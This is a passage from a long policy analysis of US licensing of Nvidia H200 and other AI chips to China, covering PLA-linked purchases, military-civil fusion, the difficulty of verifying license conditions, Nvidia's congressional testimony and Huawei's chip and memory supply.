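The best evidence of purchases is about universities with military ties, not the PLA. For the Reuters article *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, Baptista (2026) reviewed 26 purchasing and corporate records. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites, bought two H200s in October 2026. The United States had put the university on the Entity List in 2001.

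The university paid the equivalent of $123,000, or more than $60,000 a chip. Lenovo had charged about $23,000 a chip in Hsu's much larger order, so the middleman may have made a large profit, unless the price included other equipment. The chips were for the university's management school, so they may not have been meant for designing weapons.

Rentals by other parts of the university are more suggestive. In January 2026 its cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts for servers with eight H200s each, to adapt AI models and train them by trial and error. Nvidia had delivered almost no H200s under license by mid-July, so these chips must either have reached China some other way or have been in servers abroad. In April another institute rented at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluids. An engineer could use such simulations to design a missile or a civilian airliner, and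 Baptista found nothing in the records showing which these were for.

Eight H200s running for seven months at 40% use could perform about 6 × 10²² operations. That is enough to train nearly 60 of the recognition models in the worked example, but less than a thousandth of what the large general model needs. Each contract cost about half as much as the two chips the university bought outright, which helps to explain why military buyers like renting. WireScreen also found that the PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force agreed to spend about $2.8 million on rented chip time, enough to rent roughly 200 chips for a year at the university's rates.

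C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, counted university purchases more systematically. It identified at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. C4ADS could count only chips that the documents mention, so the true number is probably higher. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) described how another blacklisted institution continued to receive Nvidia products.

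Not every project at a buyer with military ties is military. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) includes a request from Shanghai Maritime University for two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely. It also includes a contract at an institute under China's industry ministry for four A100s for a system to manage communications. Counting every chip at a university with defense contracts as a weapons chip would greatly overstate the problem.

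### DeepSeek in uniform

The PLA can also benefit from American chips without having any, by downloading models that civilian companies trained on them. The Wire China reports that Epoch AI found developers had used Western hardware to train over 90% of 130 language models released in China between 2017 and 2024.

In October 2025 Reuters published a review of hundreds of research papers, patents and purchasing records on military AI. Reuters found a dozen PLA requests that year for DeepSeek's models and one for Alibaba's Qwen, according to the reprint in the Taipei Times (2025). The Jamestown Foundation counted dozens of purchasing documents for DeepSeek-based tools in six months in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, so the Reuters figure is probably low. Defense companies had won some of the contracts.

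The most weapon-like product in the Reuters review is a vehicle that the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled in February 2025. It uses DeepSeek's technology and can carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometers an hour, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. Communist Party officials promoted the vehicle as a showcase, but its unveiling does not show that the army uses it in the field. Norinco has not identified the chips on board, so the vehicle's known link to American chips is through DeepSeek's training.

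The patents and papers are evidence of experiments and ideas, such as drone swarms that recognize targets and robot dogs that scout in packs. Researchers can patent a design that never works. Reuters also found military institutions still using Nvidia A100s, according to The Decoder. That is more direct evidence of American chips in military research than a request to buy them. But an A100 in a laboratory in 2025 could have arrived legally before the ban, so it doesn't show that the controls had failed.

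McFaul and Bresnick describe what the PLA wants from these models. In August 2025 a unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, analyze flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based command system for groups of unmanned vehicles. In March a unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber training range connected to DeepSeek, with functions including "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Most of this is staff work, planning or hacking. It could make the PLA faster and more dangerous in a war, but only the command system for unmanned vehicles comes close to what most people would call a weapon.

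This indirect route is the best argument for limiting how many chips China can get. The PLA seems to rely on commercial models that took thousands of chips to train, and such limits can slow the development of the next generation of those models. They can't affect models DeepSeek has already published, because the PLA can keep its copies indefinitely.

### What US officials have concluded

In the Pentagon's latest annual report on China's military, released in December 2025, analysts wrote that China had kept investing in AI throughout 2024 for unmanned systems, intelligence, decision-making, cyber operations and information campaigns, according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*. They judged that China was still developing the concepts and capabilities needed for what the PLA calls "intelligentized" warfare, which uses AI throughout weapons,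 command and logistics. That fits the CSET finding of many small experiments better than it fits the idea that the PLA already uses AI weapons widely.

The Pentagon said smuggling networks had likely allowed companies such as DeepSeek and Huawei to get American semiconductors for projects with potential military significance, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). It was describing companies' purchases, and it hedged about both the smuggling and the military use. Its analysts presumably had access to secret intelligence, so it is notable that they did not make a stronger claim in public.

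In their 2025 threat assessment, US intelligence agencies judged that the PLA probably planned to use language models to create fake news, imitate people online and support attacks on networks, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. This prediction is about software used for deception and hacking more than for drones or missiles.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, came closest to Rudd's wording in its annual report of 18 November 2026. The commission said China's military was seeking advanced Nvidia chips for AI-enabled weapons (AsiaOne, *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs*, 2026). It also said China was trying to evade export controls to get the chips behind its "intelligentization drive" (Stan, *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*, 2026).

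The commission at least stated the claim as its own finding, while Rudd had mostly repeated it from Warren's question. Congress created the commission to look for security risks in trade with China, so its members are unlikely to understate them. Its finding is also about what the PLA is seeking, which the purchasing records already support fairly well. Those records are much weaker evidence of how many chips the PLA has and what it has built with them.

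### Would the PLA trust American chips?

Jensen Huang argues that the Chinese military avoids American chips because its supply could be cut off. A cautious general might also suspect the US government of tampering with the hardware. Nvidia's spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times in June that China's own chips could meet every military need, with millions to spare.

The purchasing records contradict part of this. PLA units kept asking for Nvidia chips by name after each round of controls, even though the risk of a cutoff was by then real. WireScreen found that some units wanted Nvidia chips placed inside servers from approved Chinese brands, such as Inspur and Sugon, so the purchase would look domestic. These units had evidently been told to buy Chinese products but wanted American chips enough to get around the instruction.

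Huang's argument also depends on how the chip is used. A PLA laboratory that trains a recognition model on an H100 can keep using both the model and the chip after Washington stops all sales, though repairs and software support become harder to get. The laboratory can reduce the risk of tampering by keeping the machine off outside networks. Generals have much more reason to worry about a chip inside a missile or command center that must work on the first day of a war, so an army would most want domestic chips there.

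Some evidence also supports Huang's side. McFaul and Bresnick found that many requests specified domestic technology, and they can't assess how widely the PLA uses American chips. The *Times* cites Jamestown's finding that military suppliers advertised their use of Huawei chips. It also says some units may have wanted Nvidia chips to take apart, so they could copy them or look for weaknesses.

Rizzo also pointed out that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the PLA had requested. He is right that the PLA's requests were too small to support a leading general model, but a weapons laboratory doesn't need one. It could train a model to recognize ships on a single H200 in a month, and simulate an airframe on the 24 A100s that Northwestern Polytechnical rented. His description of the problem as "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" is hard to reconcile with 177 records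 naming the A100, even if many of those orders failed.

Costello asked how many of its advanced chips Nvidia would find it acceptable for the PLA to have. The number barely matters for narrow weapon software, because a few chips are enough and Chinese ones would probably work. It matters more for large models, simulations and processing intelligence in bulk, where hundreds or thousands of good chips could save the PLA months of work. Nobody outside the Chinese and American governments seems to know how many the PLA has.

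## Whether civilian buyers can be kept separate from the military

The largest buyers in the released license records are civilian companies that run video apps, search engines and ride-hailing services. If the chips are used only for these services, licensed sales do little for the PLA, and smuggling is the main concern for anyone who shares Rudd's worry about weapons. But if the PLA can also get access to the chips, licensing sales to a company such as Tencent partly supplies the military.

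The chip alone doesn't distinguish civilian buyers from military ones, because the same H200 can both recommend videos and simulate a missile. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing said earlier administrations had recognized that such chips have "significant military and civilian applications".

The PLA could benefit from civilian buyers' chips without taking them, by renting time on them or using models trained on them. Inspectors might notice missing servers but are much less likely to notice a rental, and downloading a published model may not break any American rule.

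### Military-civil fusion on paper and in practice

Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy in the mid-2010s, and in January 2017 the Communist Party set up a commission under Xi to run it. Chinese policy documents call for technology to move both ways, from civilian companies to the armed forces and from military laboratories to civilian products. The State Council applied this to AI in its July 2017 development plan, which calls for regular coordination among universities, companies and the arms industry. The plan also calls for AI to support command decisions, war games and defense equipment, and encourages civilian researchers to join major defense projects.

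The plan is good evidence of what the government wants, but not of what companies do. Chinese officials have used the phrase less since about 2021, preferring "integrated national strategic systems and capabilities", though the policy has probably changed less than the wording.

John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China (2026), takes the strongest view of how well fusion works. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick on 28 January, he wrote that the strategy "makes it impossible to distinguish between commercial and military entities". He also relies on Chinese law, which obliges organizations to cooperate with state intelligence. That duty doesn't obviously cover helping an army unit with sonar software, but a company that refused could hardly count on a Chinese court to support it.

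Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued nearly the opposite in a 2021 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They thought American officials had mistaken a Chinese goal for something China had already achieved. State-owned arms makers still dominated military work, and private companies found it hard to get any. China was partly trying to copy the Pentagon's dealings with Silicon Valley.

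The PLA's chip buying is a good reason to doubt Moolenaar's claim that separating civilian buyers from the military is "impossible". One of its laboratories advertised for 16 H100s, and a blacklisted university with military ties paid more than $60,000 apiece for two H200s. Such purchases would be hard to explain if the army could freely use the H200s that several internet companies hold, roughly 10,000 each. The AI contracts that Georgetown researchers counted average fewer than two per supplier, which suggests that the army is trying out suppliers. This also supports Moolenaar a little, because it means that a great many organizations are willing to work for the army if it pays them.

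Even if civilian and military chips are fairly separate today, that separation could fail in a war over Taiwan, which Rudd's old command was preparing for. China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian property in an emergency, and a large data center is easy to find. Chips seized at the start of such a war would come too late to help design a missile, but the PLA could use them at once to read intercepted messages.

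### The Chinese military companies list

Congress created the Chinese military companies list in section 1260H of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021. The law requires the Pentagon to update the list every year until the end of 2030. The list covers companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States.

A company qualifies for the list if the PLA owns or controls it, or if it acts on the PLA's behalf. It also qualifies under a much looser test, if it is a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defense industry. Research partnerships with the industry ministry, a license to make military goods, or premises in a fusion enterprise zone can count as contributing, so a company can be listed without having sold anything to the PLA.

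American judges have differed on whether the Pentagon can justify listing companies as tied to the Chinese military. In 2021 a federal judge blocked the listing of the phone maker Xiaomi under an earlier law because he found the Pentagon's evidence too weak. In September 2025 another judge upheld the listing of the drone maker DJI under section 1260H but rejected several of the Pentagon's reasons.

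The main legal penalty for a listed company is lost business with the Pentagon. Since 30 June 2026 the department has been barred from signing contracts with listed companies, and a year later it must also stop buying their products through other suppliers. Being listed doesn't freeze a company's assets and, unlike being on the Entity List, adds no license requirements for selling chips to the company.

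BIS also applies its own test, under regulations that define a military user as an army, a police force, an intelligence service, or anyone whose work is meant to support military uses. The Commerce Department can treat Alibaba as a civilian buyer while the Pentagon calls it a Chinese military company, without either department breaking the law. Still, an official deciding whether Alibaba can buy chips should want to know why the Pentagon reached its view.

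Whether civilian buyers can be kept separate from the military came up often because Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD account for about 31% of the approved chips. Inquisitr noted that some approved buyers were added to the list only after BIS had cleared their licenses, so BIS cannot fairly be accused of ignoring the list in every case.

That excuse doesn't work for Tencent, which the Pentagon listed in January 2025 and which accounts for 17% of the approved chips. It is also weaker than it looks for Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg had told Congress in October that all three belonged on the list, and BIS didn't approve its first H200 licenses until February 2026.

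Tencent called its listing a mistake and said it was not a military company or supplier. Alibaba has said that it is not a Chinese military company and has no part in military-civil fusion, and Baidu has called the suggestion that it is a military company baseless. The legal test is loose enough that a company could be telling the truth about its sales and still qualify for the list.

### The allegations against Alibaba and DeepSeek

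The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that a White House memo accused Alibaba of giving the Chinese government and the PLA access to customer data, including payment records, and providing them with AI services. The memo also reportedly said that Alibaba employees had told the PLA about software flaws that the software's makers had not yet discovered, which an army could use to break into computers.

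The memo drew on declassified intelligence, but the newspaper could not verify the claims and the White House did not publish its evidence. Alibaba called the claims completely false and questioned the motives of whoever had leaked them. China's embassy in Washington also rejected them.

These claims are mainly relevant to whether Alibaba would refuse a request from the army. None is about Nvidia chips, though the AI services would presumably run on chips of some kind. If the memo is right, a certificate that Alibaba's H200s are for civilian use gives very little assurance. Within weeks of the leak, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy H200s, and BIS later approved 75,000 chips for Alibaba. Some officials must have disbelieved the memo or decided that the license conditions would be enough to manage the risk. Nobody in the government has publicly explained which.

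There is more documentary evidence against DeepSeek. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to. The official said that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in purchasing records of the PLA and its suppliers, and that it had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get restricted chips. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters. Nvidia said its review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

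Moolenaar's January letter cites research finding that PLA institutions, including military hospitals and defense mobilization planners, had begun to use DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek publishes those models for anyone to download and run, so a military hospital could use them and appear in the purchasing records without DeepSeek's knowledge. The records are therefore much stronger evidence that the PLA uses DeepSeek's models than that the company works for the PLA. The State Department official made the stronger claim that DeepSeek helped the military "willingly," but offered no public evidence for it.

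Moolenaar also obtained internal Nvidia records. According to the letter, they show that Nvidia's staff helped DeepSeek train its V3 model efficiently through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", in only 2.788 million hours of H800 time. DeepSeek had published the same figure, and nearly the same phrase about co-design, in its technical report on V3 in December 2024, so Nvidia's staff may have been partly summarizing that report. The records are also a little less damning because chipmakers routinely help large customers use their products well.

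The letter is more persuasive about timing. Moolenaar concedes that when Nvidia gave this help, DeepSeek was not on any American blacklist and "nothing in the public record flagged it as a military contractor". Nvidia could have screened DeepSeek perfectly and still approved it. The military use came later, and a certificate signed at the time of sale cannot rule out future military use.

It is hard to see how license conditions could deal with this. The January rule restricts what a company that rents out H200s may do with trained models, but the PLA got DeepSeek's models because DeepSeek released them publicly. In his letter, Moolenaar asked the Commerce Department for measures that would reliably prevent "the type of access the PLA gained from DeepSeek". For a company like Alibaba, which also publishes models, that would mean forbidding it to release any model it trained on H200s. Moolenaar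 seems to accept this consequence, since he wants the rule enforced even if that "effectively prevents H200 exports to the PRC altogether".

### Checking the conditions once the chips are in China

The laboratory test is the easiest safeguard to verify because it takes place in the United States before the chips leave, but it does not affect who uses them.

The promise about military use is much harder to check. The exporter signs it but relies mostly on what the buyer has said. American law punishes false statements, so Nvidia has good reason not to lie, but it can still sign a false certificate in good faith if a customer lies to it. BIS can ask to visit the buyer afterwards. In mainland China such visits go through the Chinese commerce ministry, under an understanding the two governments reached in 2004, so the buyer is likely to know the inspectors are coming.

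If inspectors do get in, they can catch diversion on a large scale, but they will usually miss the small number of chips that a narrow weapons program needs. A company with 10,000 H200s, eight to a server, has 1,250 servers. If it has secretly sent a tenth of them to the army, an inspector who looks for 30 servers chosen at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If it has sent only two servers, which hold the 16 chips that the PLA laboratory wanted, the inspector would have to look for about 370 to have an even chance.

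Inspectors who count servers will also miss any military work done on chips that stay in place. Training a ship-recognition model takes one H200 about a month, which is one ten-thousandth of what the company's chips can do in that time and too little for an inspector to notice. A large general model would keep all 10,000 chips busy for most of a year. An inspector could hardly overlook that, but it would look like civilian work, because a civilian company might train exactly the same model for its own customers.

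The limits on remote access depend on the buyer's records of who logged in and what they ran. Cloud companies keep such records, and BIS could demand them as a condition of the license. But a Chinese company that complied might break China's Data Security Law, which forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without Beijing's approval. Even complete records would identify customers only by the names they gave. Some PLA units already buy through shell companies, which could also open cloud accounts.

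Customer screening has the same weakness, and Chinese companies also have a reason not to do it. It means asking Tencent or Alibaba to turn away their own country's military on Washington's behalf. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organizations to help carry out foreign measures that Beijing considers discriminatory. A cloud company that cited an American certificate to justify refusing the PLA might face legal trouble in China.

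The best argument for the safeguards is that a company expecting to buy 75,000 chips would be foolish to risk them by passing 16 to the army. This probably did keep some buyers careful while they expected more deliveries. But Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China, so the companies that already have them have no future shipments to lose. They could still lose access to other American technology if BIS put them on the Entity List, which matters more to Tencent than to a small dealer with an empty office.

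The chips' location also matters. Beijing has pushed companies to keep most of their licensed H200s outside mainland China. The PLA can't requisition chips held abroad, and American inspectors may find it easier to visit them there. This doesn't prevent remote use, but China's own import policy may have done more than the certificates to keep the army from getting the chips themselves.

### How carefully BIS looked

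Checks after a sale are so difficult that a lot depends on the review before it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee said, in remarks reported by Inquisitr, that every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low". A rating that was the same for every buyer, including a carmaker and a video app, can't have helped officials choose among them.

On the day the records came out, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff in recent months to speed up H200 approvals. Two of them said he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026).

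BIS does not seem to have answered this report directly. Asked about the license records, its spokesperson told CNBC the same day that decisions involve "consultation among multiple U.S. Government agencies". That could be true even if the report is right, because a department can be consulted and then overruled. Under export licensing rules, departments that object can appeal to more senior officials and eventually to the president, so overruling them is not improper in itself. The report's anonymous sources did not say which departments objected, to which buyers, or whether any of them appealed.

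Other people defended the process. Nvidia's spokesman John Rizzo said it had taken more than half a year, a figure that seems to include approvals made over the summer. Nvidia applied to supply Tencent on 19 December 2025, and BIS granted its first H200 licenses in February, so some decisions took ten weeks at most. The Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon pointed out that BIS had approved only about one chip in four and didn't seem to be approving everything "willy nilly". But BIS may have reached that share largely by capping the number of chips per buyer, which limits how much compute a company gets but doesn't show that anyone looked into its ties to the army. Gregory Meeks, the House committee's senior Democrat, thought BIS had approved licenses "with little scrutiny".

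### What Nvidia's general counsel said under oath

On 2 December 2026, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, answered lawmakers' questions under oath and in private for nine and a half hours. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026) that night. The 183-page transcript came out on 7 December, along with the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript* (2026).

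Teter was not a neutral witness. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) describes the campaign he led to sell more chips to China. The House summary has the opposite slant, since Mast wants tighter controls. *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* (Gooding, 2026) reports that the White House had sent Teter's attorneys an instruction about executive privilege, though Teter said it had not restricted his answers.

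Teter testified that Nvidia had refused companies' requests to join military-related work, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia General Counsel Says Chipmaker Refused Military-Project Requests* (2026). "We push them away," Teter said of these companies, adding that there had been "many occasions", according to Raw Story's *5 explosive admissions from Nvidia lawyer in closed-door hearing transcript* (2026). Neither article names the companies or says what they wanted.

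If the refusals happened as Teter described, Nvidia does turn down customers who admit to military plans, which helps its case somewhat. But a customer who has heard about the refusals will keep quiet about such plans next time, or send a middleman. The testimony also gives some support to Rudd's claim about demand, at least if some of these companies were Chinese.

Teter recounts receiving the proposed national security conditions for the H200 sales from Kessler around early 2026. Teter passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, collected their edits and, at Kessler's request, presented the companies' position on a call among government agencies.

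The House summary says that Chinese military companies "helped write" the conditions, which is a stretch. The companies commented on a draft, and the summary does not identify any edit that BIS accepted. Regulators often ask companies whether a rule is workable, but these conditions were meant to restrain the companies commenting on them, and Nvidia, which stood to earn billions from the sales, passed their comments to the government. The committee could show how much the comments mattered by publishing a comparison of the draft and final conditions.

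Teter also confirmed that Chinese customers had asked Nvidia to use Maginfra and New Matrix, the suspected smuggling fronts in the license records, to handle their H200 purchases. When lawmakers asked about those suspicions, Teter questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered.

If Teter meant that Beijing could get hold of any chip once it was in China, that answer makes a serious point. Moolenaar believes much the same thing and concludes that the chips should stay out of China. But Teter's company was signing certificates that its customers would keep the chips from the army, which are pointless if diversion inside China doesn't matter.

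Nvidia apparently did not check where its chips ended up inside China, either. Teter knew of no such checks, according to Evans (2026), who summarized the transcript in a newsletter's chat. Nvidia did try to verify deliveries to Megaspeed in Southeast Asia, but "we weren't able to get the access that we wanted to get", Teter said. Teter told Huang to block Megaspeed, and dated the block to October 2025, although other accounts put it in June. Nvidia may never have told the server makers who sell its chips in the region about the block. If so, the block had a big gap, because buyers often get their chips from a company like Lenovo and never deal with Nvidia.

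Teter also indicated that in 2025 he might not have taken a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. Fifty is a tiny number for a company that ships millions of chips, but 50 Blackwells are equivalent to about 110 H200s, and a weapons laboratory could use them to train about a hundred ship-recognition models in a month.

It isn't clear who at Nvidia should have worried about this. According to Meeks, whom *WRAPUP 8-Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls* (2026) quotes, Huang had told lawmakers the day before that Teter was in charge of export compliance, but Teter said it "really wasn't him". Mast said Nvidia probably had the controls of a video game chipmaker. Nvidia responded that evening by pointing to new safeguards. The tracking software it announced in November should help it find 50 missing chips in a rented data center abroad, but Nvidia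 can't tell from a chip's location whose work the chip is doing.

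## What sales do to chip supply in China and the United States

License conditions can't reliably stop the PLA from using a civilian buyer's chips, so the case for selling American chips to China depends largely on whether Huawei can replace them. If it can, refusing to sell costs Nvidia money without much reducing China's compute. Otherwise, each refusal leaves China with less compute.

Critics of the sales also say that American buyers wait longer when Nvidia makes chips for China, a complaint unrelated to the PLA. Warren raised a version of this in her second and third questions to Rudd.

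Both disputes depend largely on the supply of one component, high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor, which lets a chip like the H200 read its memory very quickly. China makes little HBM, and manufacturers elsewhere don't make enough to meet demand.

### How much Huawei makes

The research group Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips, up from 800,000 in 2025, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would make less than 4% as much compute. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so the figures are the same in H200 equivalents.

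| Huawei chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H200 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The last column follows from Epoch AI's total and its finding that an Ascend 950 does arithmetic about half as fast as an H100. More than 40% of Huawei's compute in 2026 therefore depends on foreign memory that China can't legally replace.

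The conversion probably overstates how useful Huawei's chips are, because Huawei's CANN software is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but it never completed a training run and went back to Nvidia.

Huawei does better in other comparisons. Tom's Hardware places the 950PR between the H100 and the H200, and cites an estimate that it is 2.8 times as fast as the H20. That estimate relies on 4-bit numbers, which Nvidia's Hopper chips don't support directly. With 8-bit numbers, which both companies' chips support, the 950PR runs at about half the H200's speed and reads its memory a third as fast. 4-bit numbers are often precise enough for running a finished model, so a company that mainly needs to process long prompts, the job Huawei designed the chip for, may get more from the 950PR than the table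 implies.

People on both sides of the debate over export controls have had a stake in these numbers. In 2025 Nvidia told the US government that Huawei would sell a million AI chips that year, far more than Commerce Secretary Lutnick had estimated, according to The Wire China. Nvidia wanted looser controls, and a high forecast for Huawei supported its case.

Chris McGuire, the former official who later criticized the H200 approvals, argued in a December 2025 CFR article that Huawei was falling further behind. Even assuming that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, which he called very aggressive, and 2 million in 2026, he calculated that it would produce only 5% of Nvidia's compute in the first year and 4% in the second. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is also 800,000 chips. He therefore underestimated how many chips Huawei could make, but his conclusion about the gap has held up.

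The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gave a lower estimate of Chinese production. Its paper *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (March 2026) put a million exported chips at about four times what China could make domestically that year, which implies roughly 250,000 H200 equivalents for the whole country. Estimates of Chinese output differ widely, as Epoch AI's figure for Huawei alone is twice that, even without the chips that use foreign HBM.

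Shipment data provide a partial check on the 1.5 million figure. The market researcher IDC found that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). To reach 1.5 million for the year, Huawei would have to ship about 62% more chips in the second half than in the first, which is not implausible.

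IDC put Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, at 7% of the market, Cambricon at 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin at 4% and Hygon at 3%. The four companies together shipped about 380,000 chips in six months. If their average chip is half as fast as an H200, which is only a guess, they added about 190,000 H200 equivalents.

Cambricon's share works out to about 100,000 chips. JP Morgan had forecast 300,000 to 350,000 for the year, according to Tom's Hardware, but it was counting chips at the start of manufacturing. Chips take about eight months to become finished modules, so many of the chips in that forecast would not ship until 2027.

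### Why China can't quickly make more

Export controls keep SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. SMIC uses older machines and prints the finest patterns in several passes, which is slower and costs more. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, according to Epoch AI. The process Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million.

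Huawei could compensate by making each piece of silicon bigger, but a bigger piece is more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of small phone processors measuring 137 square millimeters work, but at the same defect rate only 12% of pieces measuring 800 square millimeters would.

The 910C contains two pieces of about 665 square millimeters each, and at that rate about 18% of them would be good. About 35% of the 400-square-millimeter pieces in the 950 would be good. Huawei probably made the pieces smaller for this reason, which helps explain why the 950 does less arithmetic than the older 910C. TSMC reportedly made many of the pieces in the 910C before the United States found out that a shell company had been buying them for Huawei.

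SMIC may have enough machines for Huawei's current needs. The research firm SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 silicon wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027, and thought Huawei's Ascend AI chips would need at most 20,000. But phone chips use the same production lines. Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, has acknowledged that China's advanced factories can't supply enough for both phones and AI chips, according to *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

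Memory is the tighter limit. In the last months of 2024, just before American controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smugglers and on Chinese manufacturers, above all CXMT, which is only starting to produce HBM. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, it would make about a million H200 equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output.

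Even the figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in the 2026 estimate may be too high. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. But Huawei was shipping what it called its own HBM without naming a source. Huawei may have a Chinese supplier it wants to protect from sanctions, or it may be relabeling foreign memory.

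These limits could loosen a great deal by the end of the decade. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI projects that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H200 equivalents in 2030. Epoch AI correctly presents this as evidence that Huawei will still trail Nvidia, but the amount of compute a weapons laboratory needs doesn't depend on Nvidia's output. Even 12 million H200 equivalents would be plenty for any military program described in the PLA's purchasing records.

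### What licensed sales could add

By May 2026 the US government had approved about 880,000 AI chips for China. That is almost exactly Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output for the year in H200 equivalents, so if all of the chips had arrived, they would have doubled the supply from Huawei alone. On the Institute for Progress's lower estimate of Chinese production, they would have added about three and a half times as much as all of China's chipmakers combined.

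The roughly 100,000 H200s that Nvidia actually delivered under license were worth about six weeks of Huawei's production.

The H200 also comes with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the part China finds hardest to get. Even if every approved chip had been an H200, which has 141 gigabytes, together they would have carried about 124 million gigabytes of HBM. On Epoch AI's assumptions, Huawei's 2026 chips contain about 23 million gigabytes of Chinese-made HBM. The United States bans the sale of HBM by itself to China, but it was prepared to approve more than five times that amount if it was attached to an Nvidia or AMD processor.

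In the short run, sales of these chips would add to China's supply more than they would displace Huawei's sales. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in the autumn that the supply of Ascend chips fell far short of domestic demand, and he urged suppliers to work faster and produce more. He had no plans for a broad push abroad. Prices for the 950PR had risen by about a third since the start of the year, and Huxiu attributed the increases across the Ascend range mainly to the cost of HBM. If Tencent bought an H200 in that market, another Chinese company would buy the Ascend that Tencent no longer needed. Refusing to sell therefore slows China for now, because it reduces the country's chip supply by nearly the full amount refused.

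### Whether sales would keep China dependent

Supporters of sales can accept all this and still object that, in the longer run, a shortage pushes Chinese companies toward Huawei. Nvidia told investors in August that its exclusion from China's data centers was helping competitors win customers and developers. Nvidia benefits if policymakers believe this, but such gains are also a fairly obvious consequence of leaving a market.

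Some evidence supports the worry. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments in the first half of 2026. DeepSeek also released tools that let programmers use the same Python commands for Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. The whole case for sales depends on programmers being locked in to Nvidia, and these tools weaken that lock-in. Programmers who have the tools will keep them even if Washington approves more H200 sales.

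Epoch AI describes how this could reinforce itself. Chinese laboratories short of compute push Ascend chips to their limits and report problems to Huawei, which then fixes its software and designs the next chip around the laboratories' needs. For now, though, those laboratories still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them, and DeepSeek's trouble with R2 suggests why.

Jensen Huang says Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) reports that by the time Trump approved H200 sales, Beijing had switched to encouraging companies to use domestic chips. Beijing then kept out most of the H200s that Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell. American Affairs, a policy journal, reports that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who oversees China's semiconductor policy, still strongly backs the strategy of building around Huawei, although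 other Chinese chip companies are wary of Huawei's power.

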